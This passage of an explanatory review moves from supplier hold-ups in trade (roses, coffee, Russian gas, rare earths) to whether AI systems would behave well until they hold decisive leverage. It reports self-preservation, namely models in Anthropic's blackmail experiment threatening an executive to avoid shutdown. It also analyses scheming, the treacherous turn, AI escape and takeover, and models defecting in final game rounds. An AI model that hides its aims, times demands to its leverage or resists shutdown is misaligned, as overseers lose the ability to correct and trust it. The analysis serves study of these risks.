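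After Kenya's election of December 2007, violence kept many rose exporters in the affected regions from harvesting all the roses they had promised. A missing shipment was therefore no sign of bad faith, but the exporters still had to choose which buyers to disappoint. They were most reliable toward buyers they had dealt with for a moderate length of time, and less reliable toward those they had dealt with for a shorter or longer time. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this to reputation, because a new relationship isn't yet worth much and in an old one the exporter no longer needs to prove it is reliable.

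The oldest customers, who had the longest records to rely on, did not get the best service in the crisis. But the exporters don't seem to have exploited anyone. Ksoll and colleagues, whose study the review also cites, found that foreign buyers could not switch to growers in peaceful parts of Kenya or in Ethiopia. Exporters who still had roses therefore had some leverage, but prices did not rise. The exporters expected the trade to return to normal, which is when the theory predicts restraint.

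### Coffee contracts after a price jump

Rose traders know when Valentine's Day is and plan for it. Blouin and Macchiavello (2019) studied what suppliers do after a surprise, using 800 forward contracts in which more than 300 coffee exporters from 21 developing countries had promised to deliver coffee at a later date. Some contracts fixed the price in advance, while others set it at the world price on delivery plus an agreed premium.

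Comparing the two kinds of contract helps separate exporters who chose not to deliver from those who couldn't. Suppose an exporter has agreed to sell 100 tonnes at a fixed $3,000 a tonne and the world price rises to $4,000. It can gain $100,000 by selling the coffee to somebody else. An exporter whose contract follows the world price gains nothing by doing that, but a failed harvest would hurt both. Blouin and Macchiavello measured unexpected price changes by dividing the world price at delivery by the price expected in the futures market when the contract was signed.

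After a large unexpected rise in coffee prices, exporters were significantly more likely to default on fixed-price contracts but not on other contracts. Defaults were fairly rare overall, and about half were probably deliberate. Some exporters defaulted after prices rose late in the season, when they had already paid the farmers and had the coffee in the warehouse. Defaulting exporters also tended to stay in business afterward, so financial trouble is an unlikely explanation.

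Buyers were more likely to drop an exporter that had defaulted during a price jump. But one buyer said that enforcing a contract was almost impossible and that refusing the coffee wasn't always a good choice, so when exporters asked for more money, "the majority of the time we accept it". An exporter that expects buyers to accept has less reason to keep to the original price.

Mistrust does harm mainly through the contracts that people avoid. A fixed price protects an exporter if the market falls, but buyers are more willing to offer one in older relationships. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the average exporter produces 16% less than it would if courts enforced every contract perfectly. Buyers' caution also distorts the record of defaults. The exporters they trust least tend to get contracts that follow the world price. Those exporters have nothing to gain by breaking such contracts,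 so the deliberate defaults occur among exporters whom buyers trusted more.

Most of these defaults were breaches of contract but not hold-ups. The exporter wants more money because someone else is offering it. A buyer that loses a shipment loses a good bargain, but it can usually buy similar coffee at the world price and has no large investment tied to one exporter. The default comes closer to a hold-up if the buyer has promised that particular coffee to a roaster and can't find more in time.

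### When future business shrinks

A supplier can also become less restrained when it has less future business to lose. Large American airlines pay regional partners to fly some of their local routes, and no contract can fully cover how the partners must swap landing slots in bad weather. Gil, Kim and Zanarone studied these arrangements after the 2008 financial crisis. They found that a large airline was less likely to keep outsourcing a given route to a partner when it could expect less from its whole relationship with that partner. This fits the theory but isn't evidence of breach or hold-up, because an airline that no longer trusts an informal arrangement can end it before anyone breaks a promise.

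Bernasconi and colleagues (2022) found a sharper reaction among electricity producers in Colombia. When the authorities announced a reform that would make it harder to collude on high prices, bids by some of the producers, whom the researchers took to be a cartel, collapsed right away, before the reform took effect. Backward induction predicts much the same when everyone learns that an arrangement is about to end. But the cartel members were restraining one another at their customers' expense, so the customers gained from the breakdown.

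A new source of supply can disrupt good relationships as well as bad ones. Ghani and Reed (2022) studied ice retailers in Sierra Leone who supplied small fishing boats and all depended on a single manufacturer. When ice was short, the retailers served their most loyal customers first. After a second manufacturer entered the market, these relationships broke down until the retailers began to compete by offering credit.

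### Russian gas

Moscow began selling gas to Western Europe in 1968 and continued through the Cold War. Its disputes with Ukraine interrupted deliveries in 2006 and 2009, but the trade kept growing. By 2021, Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports, according to the International Energy Agency. Europe could not replace that much gas in a single winter.

The first squeeze involved no obvious breach. The agency estimated that Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled exporter, sent Europe about a quarter less gas in the last three months of 2021 than a year earlier, despite very high prices. Gazprom replied that it was delivering everything its long-term contracts required. President Putin suggested that more gas would flow once Germany approved a new pipeline, Nord Stream 2. But Russia had been refilling its own stores after a cold winter, so it is hard to tell how much of the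 drop was deliberate.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its demands became explicit. It told European buyers to pay through rouble accounts, and in late April it cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused. In June Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, and blamed sanctions for delaying the return of a turbine. It stopped the flow completely around the start of September, citing an oil leak. The Kremlin's spokesman then said full deliveries would not resume until the West lifted its sanctions. Explosions wrecked the pipeline later that month.

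In 2024 an arbitration tribunal awarded the German importer Uniper more than €13 billion for gas that Gazprom had failed to deliver, which supports a finding that Gazprom breached its contract. The demand over sanctions also looks like hold-up in the strict sense, because it used Europe's dependence to seek something unrelated to the price of gas.

It is less clear that Russia acted because its leverage had reached a peak. Russia was at war, and its leaders may have been willing to lose a lot of money. They also had less future business to protect, because in March 2022 the European Commission had proposed cutting the EU's demand for Russian gas by two-thirds within the year. But that proposal can't explain Russia's 2021 supply cuts, which came before it.

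Russia gained money at first. The European gas price rose from around €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to above €300 in August 2022. Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas rose by 28% in 2022, although much of that came from oil. But the sanctions stayed in place, Gazprom's exports beyond the former Soviet Union fell from 185 billion cubic meters in 2021 to 101 billion in 2022, and in 2023 the company made its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

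Europe replaced most of the Russian gas faster than many people had expected, but it did without some of it. EU gas use fell 13% in 2022, according to the International Energy Agency, partly because of mild weather and factories cutting production. European buyers outbid Asian ones for gas shipped by sea, and Germany opened its first terminal for such gas in December 2022. Russia supplied about 15% of the EU's gas imports in 2023 and 19% in 2024, according to EU figures. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end the remaining imports of Russian gas by late 2027.

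### Chinese rare earths

China's leverage in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, comes mostly from processing them. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China refined about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made about 94% of the strongest permanent magnets. Carmakers and arms manufacturers need only small quantities of rare earths, but they can't easily build motors or missiles without them.

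Customers had already had a warning in 2010, when Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for a time during a dispute over islands that both countries claim. The World Trade Organization ruled against China's export quotas in 2014, and China dropped them the next year. Japan meanwhile looked for other sources, and over more than a decade it cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

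On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports in May were about 74% lower than a year before, according to Chinese customs figures. Some carmakers had to stop production within weeks. In June the two governments reached a truce, under which China sped up the licenses and the United States lifted some of its own restrictions, including those on chip-design software. By August magnet exports had recovered.

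In October China added five more metals and said it would require licenses even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met President Xi on 30 October, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licensing system. The United States cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10% and suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

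China's commerce ministry justified the controls by national security, since many of the metals have military uses. China could also claim to be defending the earlier terms of trade, because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and had just raised its tariffs. The controls can still fairly be called a hold-up, since China obtained concessions by withholding something its customers couldn't replace. But each government had leverage over the other, unlike in the usual case of a supplier and a captive customer.

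Both truces left China able to restrict supplies again. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with possible military uses to Japan's armed forces, after Japan's prime minister had suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan might draw Japan in. Customers have used the time to develop other sources. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, and the company planned to open a large new magnet plant in 2028. Buyers of rare earths have to wait for refineries and magnet plants to be built, whereas gas buyers could redirect existing tankers.

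### Suppliers that never used their leverage

Suppose 100 suppliers could each profit from a hold-up, and five carry one out. Economists and journalists will write about the five and hardly notice the other 95. Someone who knows only the famous cases could conclude that suppliers with leverage usually hold up their buyers, when in this example only one in 20 does.

Norway could have held up its buyers in 2022 but didn't. That year it replaced Russia as the EU's largest source of gas, and Europe could not have coped without it. Norway increased production and earned record sums at market prices, but didn't threaten to cut anyone off. This doesn't show that Norway is a committed type, because it depends on its neighbors for its defense and most of its trade. Even a purely selfish supplier in that position would have lost more from a hold-up than it gained.

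Some hold-ups go unnoticed too. A customer that gives in quietly has little reason to publicize it, and the new terms may look like an ordinary renegotiation, as they did with Fisher Body. Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that trade records usually show what firms delivered but not what they had promised. Customers who expect a hold-up also often buy the supplier or avoid dealing with it. The relationships left for researchers to study are therefore disproportionately ones where the customer had reason to trust the supplier or had limited what the supplier could take.

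The coffee study avoids part of this problem because it includes the contracts that exporters honored as well as those they broke. It is the best evidence here that restraint weakens as the gain from breaking a promise grows. But the exporters were tempted by a price difference on one shipment, and most of them expected to keep selling coffee. None of the other suppliers could make a decisive demand either. Even Russia and China still had customers to lose and retaliation to fear, so any prediction of what a supplier would do without those fears goes well beyond the evidence.

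It is equally hard to learn whether a supplier had been waiting. The coffee exporters can't have planned for price jumps that the futures market didn't foresee, although some may always have been ready to take advantage of one. Russia's half-century of gas deliveries fits the waiting rule, but also fits a supplier that wanted the income until its leaders decided on war. We could tell the two apart only with evidence of what those leaders intended before 2021.

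## Would an AI system hold back until it could make one decisive demand?

None of the suppliers in the last section had enough leverage to ignore what would happen after a hold-up. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that an AI system might one day have that much leverage, and that a misaligned one would behave well until then.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, but each smarter generation has fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment, find it cooperative and let it out. The system had cooperated because it was weak, and it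 attacks without warning once it is strong enough.

Bostrom's system behaves well for the same reason as a supplier whose leverage has yet to peak. But a treacherous turn doesn't have to be planned. Bostrom also describes a system that aims to make its sponsor happy. At first it does this best by giving useful answers and earning the sponsor money. Later it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good conduct was genuine, like that of a coffee exporter that delivers reliably until a price jump makes default profitable.

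Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined a version of the argument that starts in training. Training adjusts a system so that it scores better on its tasks, and this can change its aims. A system could therefore have a reason to score well in order to protect its aims. Carlsmith finds this worrying because many different aims would provide the same reason. He considered a system that was somewhat better than people at most tasks, had coherent aims, understood its own situation, and had been trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world work. He estimated a chance of about 25% that such a system would be performing well largely to gain power later. This is a personal estimate, and the chance of a decisive demand would be lower, since the system might never get an opportunity to make one.

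Later versions of the argument change little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the system to the daughters in *King Lear*, who turned on their father as soon as he had given them power. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) summarizes the reasoning as saying that future systems will be smarter than people and will therefore have an incentive to hide their objectives until nobody can interfere. That summary omits the premise that the systems' aims would conflict with those of at least some people. Without such a conflict, even a very clever system would have no reason to hide its aims.

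### What the argument assumes

To hold back for one decisive demand, the system must want something that people would refuse to give it, and must still want it when its leverage peaks. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) expects that advanced systems will be able to plan and will have long-term motives. Whether seeking power would then be their best choice depends on how easy it is and how well people can prevent it. He is less sure in *Scheming AIs* that training would produce the necessary aims. A system that keeps looking for chances to gain power does extra reasoning that its tasks don't require, which may lower its scores.

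An AI system must also know how much leverage it has. A parts maker can learn from its order book how far a customer depends on it. A system that schedules operations for a hospital may know every detail of the schedule and still have no idea how long the staff would need to go back to scheduling by hand.

The AI system's threat also has to be credible. The hospital could switch to another company's system. It could also restart a saved copy of an older version, which no customer can do with an ordinary supplier, though the copy would be little help if it had the same aims. Stopping work is also riskier for an AI system than for a parts maker. The parts maker loses some sales, but the AI system reveals its aims to people who may be able to shut it down or retrain it.

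Finally, the argument assumes that people can't prevent the peak, for example by keeping a second system ready. They may fail to prevent it because they don't see it coming. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They also think a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety.

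### Why growing leverage matters

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows what happens when leverage doesn't grow. In this model, a system earns 1 in each period it keeps running, and each period people shut it down with probability p. At any time it can pay a one-off cost, C, to remove that risk for good, and the attempt always succeeds. With a discount factor of δ, the two choices are worth:

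- cooperating: 1/(1 − δ(1 − p))
- confronting people now: δ/(1 − δ) − C

If δ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the system confronts people if C is below about 49. If δ is 0.9 and p is 10%, it confronts them only if C is below about 3.7. The system either confronts people at once or never does, because waiting adds to the risk of shutdown and brings no advantage.

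Saklakov argues that a misaligned system would almost always remove the risk eventually. The model doesn't support such a strong claim, because with a δ of 0.9, a 10% risk and a cost of 5, a misaligned system does better by cooperating.

Saklakov also mentions that the system could gain by waiting if it became more capable over time. To change the numbers slightly, suppose δ is 0.99, p is 1%, and confrontation reduces the system's payoff by 60 today but will reduce it by only 10 in ten periods' time. Confronting people now is worth 39, cooperating forever is worth 50, and cooperating for ten periods before confronting them is worth about 82. Saklakov concludes that people and the system can coexist peacefully if it would lose by confronting them. In this example, it would lose by confronting them today, but the peace would last only ten periods.

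### Why a system might not wait

Under the waiting rule from earlier, a supplier should hold back for another year if π + δ(1 − h)G(next) > G(now). For an AI system, π is how far a year of ordinary use serves its aims, G is what it would gain by making a demand, and h is the chance that someone replaces it, retrains it or shuts it down before next year.

Suppose ordinary use is worth 1 a year to the system, and a demand would gain it 20 if made this year or 100 if made next year. Its δ is 0.95 and h is 10%. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

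| Situation | Term that changes | Value of waiting a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | None | 87 | Wait |
| It will probably be caught, or lose its place to a successor with other aims | h rises to 85% | 15 | Demand 20 now |
| Rival systems would take most of next year's gain | G(next) falls to 20 | 18 | Demand 20 now |
| It thinks that its leverage has already peaked | G(next) falls to 20 | 18 | Demand 20 now |
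| It cares little about next year | δ falls to 0.15 | 15 | Demand 20 now |
| The smaller demand would satisfy nearly all its aims | G(next) falls to 21 | 19 | Demand 20 now |
| The next update will erase its aims | h rises to 100% | 1 | Demand 20 now |

Dealing honestly for as long as possible is worth at most about 7 in any row. The reasons not to wait therefore all lead to an earlier and smaller demand, which people could more easily refuse, but none of them makes the system safe.

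This changes if the early demand would almost certainly fail. If it had a one-in-25 chance of success and failure gained the system nothing, it would be worth 0.8, less than a single year of ordinary use. Even a system about to be replaced would then do better to carry on working. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats some realistic chance of success as a condition for any rational attempt at takeover. A weak system that will soon be obsolete may therefore make no demand because it has no better option than to behave well. People can learn little from this about how a stronger successor would behave.

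### Successors and rivals

Developers replace AI models much more often than factories replace suppliers. In Carlsmith's hypothetical example from 2023, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which can't escape human control, and two years later trains GPT-8, which can. GPT-6 may keep its aims by performing well in training, but that doesn't pass them on to GPT-8.

Bostrom thought the same programmers might give the next system similar aims. A system that expected this might not mind being shut down, because its successor would pursue those aims, so h would stay low despite the replacement. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more doubtful. If training can produce many different misaligned aims, two models are unlikely to have the same ones. Even if they did, a system that cares about its own survival would gain nothing from its successor's success.

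GPT-6 could instead help GPT-8 and hope for a reward. Redwood Research compares this to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, a strategy that has had mixed results. This is another endgame problem, because GPT-8 would have no further use for GPT-6 once it had what it wanted. Carlsmith discusses a suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that advanced systems could make such bargains work by predicting each other's choices, but GPT-6 would have to predict whether GPT-8 would reward it before GPT-8 existed.

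Rivals can make a system act sooner or remove its reason to act, depending on what they compete for. Carlsmith describes a second-tier company's model that expects a general AI uprising in a few years. The model could wait and join in, but stronger systems might leave it with little or nothing. That risk lowers G(next) but not G(now), as in the table.

Competition from rival systems reduces what a supplier can gain from a demand, whether it makes the demand now or later. If the hospital could choose among ten equally good systems, a hold-up by one of them might be worth only 4 in any year. Honest dealing, worth about 7, would then be the better choice. This protection fails if all ten make the demand together, which is more likely if they are copies of the same model.

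### Aims that are short-lived or modest

A system may not care about the distant future. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to wait for a chance to escape. If AI progress were faster, that chance might come within the six months. An impatient system also cares less about future business, so it isn't safe when it has leverage.

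How much the system wants also matters. Carlsmith compares a system that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants just one or more. The first might give up a dozen paperclips today for a tiny chance of making 10<sup>70</sup> after a takeover, while the second would probably take the dozen. Modest aims are reassuring when ordinary use can satisfy them. In the table's example of nearly satisfied aims, if ordinary use were worth 4 a year instead of 1, honest dealing would be worth about 28 and the system would have no reason to make a demand.

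Good performance may not protect a system's aims either. Carlsmith notes that training continues to adjust a system after it starts deliberately scoring well, so its aims may keep changing. A system that expects its aims to change has less reason to wait to make a decisive demand.

It is also unclear what counts as one system when thousands of copies run at once. If each copy cares only about its present conversation, it has nothing to wait for and usually has little leverage. It could still make a demand if that conversation took place during an emergency, as a tug's captain could during a storm.

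A system can also misjudge its leverage. If it concludes too early that its leverage has peaked, it makes a weak demand, which at least warns people. If it expects growth that never comes, its successor may arrive before it has made any demand.

### What if people see the shift coming?

Bostrom's story depends on people not realizing what the system wants. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) considers the case where both sides know that their interests conflict and that AI is becoming more powerful. It applies Fearon and Powell's work on shifting power between states, treating people as the declining state. If people's chance of winning a conflict is about to fall sharply, they may do better to act now than to accept any deal. A system that expects people to act has a reason to strike first.

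Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in what AI systems can do may be among the most dangerous shifts, because bargaining can often keep the peace through gradual ones. He gives two reasons to expect such jumps. Models trained with more data and computing power have sometimes gained abilities abruptly, and AI systems may increasingly be able to improve AI themselves.

In the waiting rule, people who expect such a shift raise h, because they are likely to shut down or restrict the system before it peaks. The quiet waiting that Bostrom describes makes most sense for a system that people trust or underestimate, while one whose aims are widely known has more reason to act early. Goldstein's comparison with war may exaggerate how hard it is to stop an AI system, since switching one off is usually much easier than fighting a country. Switching it off becomes harder as more hospitals and factories depend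 on it.

### A demand or a seizure

When Bostrom's system turns, it takes what it wants without making a demand, which is a seizure rather than a hold-up. *Treacherous Turn*, a short summary of his idea, similarly distinguishes a weak system, which may prefer to trade, from one capable enough to get more by force.

A demand only makes sense if people still have something to hand over and are still able to do so. The system would need enough leverage to make them give in, but not so much that it could manage without their agreement. Goldstein similarly excludes systems that are vastly stronger than people from his analysis, because they would have no need to bargain.

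A system might pass through this middle range slowly, or its abilities might jump past it. Whether it would make demands depends largely on its goals. It might be able to take computing power by force, but it can't get a legal right or people's willing help that way, so it might have reason to make demands even when very powerful. Carlsmith also separates escape, in which a system copies itself to computers its developers don't control, from a takeover that disempowers people permanently. Some systems might be satisfied with escape. A system that had escaped but still needed people to run power stations and make chips could take some of what it needed but would have to ask for the rest.

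Few demands a system could make would be decisive. If people promised never to retrain it, they could break that promise once they found a replacement. The system would need something they couldn't take back, such as control of the computers it runs on or the removal of its off switch. Goldstein notes that a bargain over an off switch, or over a system's right to improve itself, directly changes the balance of power. As with the supplier's demand for the only other factory, people who understood the consequences would have good reason to refuse. They are less likely to agree to a demand the more decisive it is, so the system has less reason to wait for the chance to make it.

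### How could anyone tell patience from honesty?

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, objects to how Bostrom's argument treats evidence. A skeptical theist answers the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons for allowing suffering that people can't understand. Suffering that looks pointless is then no evidence against God, but people also can't easily learn anything about God's purposes from what happens in the world. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem. If good conduct is no evidence that a system is safe, people have just as much reason to suspect the systems they already use.

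*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. If a theory's predictions can be tested only on future superintelligent systems, there is no practical way to show that it is wrong.

The waiting rule partly answers this objection because it makes predictions about earlier systems. Suppose that training regularly produced lasting misaligned aims that differed between generations. Some systems facing replacement should then make early demands. If each generation had a 30% chance of doing so, five generations without a demand would lower the probability that the training method had this flaw from 50% to about 14%. But if the generations shared aims, or were too weak for any demand to succeed, none would have had a reason to act early, and their good conduct would be very little evidence about the training method.

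A system may also keep its word because it values doing so. Redwood Research allows that even a misaligned system might prefer a deal to aggression partly on principle. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one commenter expects developers to train systems to care about the law, ordinary ethics and obeying people. The reply is that this training would have to work by the time the first system is both willing and able to take over. Both could be right, since the training might usually work but fail in that case.

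A patient system and an honest one might respond differently to learning that they will be retired next month and replaced by a successor with different aims. The patient system would have nothing left to wait for, so it should become more willing to make a demand, while the honest one should behave as before. The most convincing evidence of honesty would be a system turning down a large gain at what it believed was its last opportunity. It would have to believe the opportunity was real, since a patient system that suspected a test would also turn the gain down.

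The size of the gain matters because a commitment can be sincere but limited. Suppose a system values keeping its word as much as a gain of 30. It will never make a demand worth 20, even just before it is retired, but it will make one worth 100. A thousand tests with gains below 30 couldn't distinguish it from a system that would keep its word however large the gain.

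## How do today's AI models behave when a game is about to end or they hold leverage?

Researchers have started to test how language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, behave when an interaction is about to end. In games with a known last round, some models cooperate to the end and others defect in the final round. In a few tests that more closely resemble hold-up, models often threatened someone when they had the chance.

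### The last of ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games tested cooperation, and four of those were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the basic version, each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator earned nothing. Before each choice, the model read the rules, the total number of rounds and both players' previous choices. The two options had neutral names such as J and F.

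Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and the models responded to this very differently:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

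These figures combine all the ten-round cooperation games. Most models in the table played each game against each opponent only once, so small differences mean little.

Claude Opus 4.6's 56.9% cooperation rate in the last round may reflect how its opponents played rather than a willingness to betray a cooperative partner. The opponents were simple programs, some of which always defected or chose at random. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of last rounds if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated the round before. It cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 in round ten, so there is no sign that the ending mattered. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten.

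Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro to the opportunist in Kreps and colleagues' model, who builds a reputation and exploits it at the end. Gemini's written reasoning referred to trust and reputation until round nine, then switched to words like "defect". This shift needn't involve a plan to deceive anyone. Duffy and colleagues noted that defecting only in the last round earns the most points against a program that punishes defection.

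Claude's behavior is harder to interpret. Its reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, as a committed type would, or may not be inclined to apply backward induction. The second explanation seems incomplete, because a model doesn't need to reason backward through ten rounds to see that 5 is more than 3 in the last one. But Claude may have been following a habit of returning cooperation, with no special rule for the last round. Such a habit looks the same as a commitment until the model has a reason to think harder about what it could gain.

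### How firm is the cooperation?

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, compared games of "exactly" ten rounds with games of "at least" ten. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 each played the other four and a copy of itself. In the open-ended games, all five models cooperated throughout. In the fixed-length games, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting in the last round of every game and in no earlier round.

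This cooperation was easy to undo. In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues asked the models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. When the instructions included the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always. The models may have cooperated in the neutral version because they guessed that the user wanted them to. I wouldn't call the switch a broken promise, since defecting in a game of points does no obvious wrong. But a customer can infer little from cooperation in the neutral game about how a model will behave when someone has told it to make money.

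Smaller models may not react to the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed end. But it didn't cooperate less in the last round. Models smaller than this behaved the same in both versions. The larger model apparently distinguished the two versions without inferring what a fixed end implied for the final move.

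A customer also can't assume that the next model will behave like the present one. In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. The decline at OpenAI wasn't uniform, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That figure can't be right, because defection rises only from about 50% to 94%, but a company would still be unpleasantly surprised if its procurement agent suddenly began defecting nearly every time.

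The equivalent for a human supplier would be a change of owner every few months. The firm would keep its name and much the same skills among its staff, but its past reliability may have depended on someone who has left.

### When any round might be the last

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave every round the same chance of being the last and told the models that chance. Models from OpenAI and Google played against each other and against ten standard strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. Players that scored well got more copies in the next phase, and low scorers could be eliminated.

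The payoffs were the same as in Affonso's basic game, so it is possible to work out when cooperation should pay. Suppose the opponent cooperates until a player defects and never cooperates again. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points on average, while one who always defects earns 5 in the first round and about 9 in the rest. The two plans are equally good when the chance of ending is 50%. (These figures ignore the experiment's limit of 30 rounds per match, which rarely applied.)

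| Chance that each round is the last | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o Mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed in the setting where future rewards no longer made up for the immediate gain from not cooperating. GPT-4o Mini became more cooperative in that setting, and its copies had died out by the third of five phases. One of its explanations acknowledged a 75% chance that the game would end, but justified cooperating because it might build trust if the game continued. Older models from the two companies had shown a similar contrast. As the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

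Payne and Alloui-Cros think the models' reasoning about time influenced their choices. When the game had a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 62.5% of the time if its explanation mentioned how long the game might last, and 81.6% if it didn't. The difference suggests such an influence, but a model can also write an explanation to suit a choice it would have made anyway.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each setting only once, and the opponents varied between tournaments. By the end of the 75% tournament, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other eight followed a strategy that opens with defection. GPT-4o Mini made only 194 choices in that tournament before it disappeared. The difference between 2% and 96% is too large for these limitations to explain, but the drop from 85% to 77% might not appear in a second run.

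Other experiments found that some models respond to how long the game is expected to last and others hardly do. Pal and colleagues raised the game's chance of ending from 1% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative, both on its first move and after a round in which both players had cooperated. GPT-5 became less likely to return to cooperation after a defection, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change their strategies. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated Dal Bó's human experiment with six models, most of them released in 2024. Like people, the models cooperated more when future rounds were possible, but they adapted less than people did to changes in the game.

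A supplier like Gemini is reliable only while the customer seems likely to stay. GPT-4o Mini would be a safer supplier, but a poor choice to negotiate for the customer.

### When the model doesn't know the ending

These findings depend on telling the model when the game will end, or how likely it is to end. Some experiments omit this information, which makes their results easy to misread. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier study of seven models. They had compared the models' play in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the textbook prediction that rational players defect from the start. But the prompt gave only the current round number, so a model in round 15 couldn't know it was the last.

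The models cooperated about 94% of the time in the first two rounds and 90% in the last five. They didn't know when the game would end, so this only shows that they keep cooperating while more rounds may follow, which is often sensible. A supplier who doesn't know that the customer is about to leave will also behave well on the last day. If the models had known which round was the last, the result would have been striking evidence that they resist the temptation to defect at the end or don't notice it.

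The same audit found a recording error that could have looked like an endgame effect in the totals. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76% as the game went on, but most of that fall came from one model, Kimi K2. It often used up its allowed output on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This affected 1,498 of the model's 1,920 choices.

Researchers can reasonably hide the end of a game if they are studying something else. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played 30 rounds but was told only that there was a good chance of another round. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimated how likely the model was to defect. Using the same method in a game with a known ending might show whether a model starts planning its last-round defection while it is still cooperating.

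### Threatened with replacement

How a model plays a prisoner's dilemma may be a poor guide to what it would demand in a hold-up. The game gives neither player much leverage, and Affonso found that models that cooperated more in it didn't demand a smaller share when they bargained. Other experiments have given a model something to threaten with.

The best-known experiments are in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in June 2025. In one, a model handled email for a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

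This is blackmail rather than hold-up, because the model threatened to reveal a secret, not to withhold its work. But its situation closely resembles that of a supplier in its last year. It had no prospect of future dealings with the executive, and its leverage would be worthless by the evening. Under the waiting rule, a system certain to be replaced has no reason to hold back.

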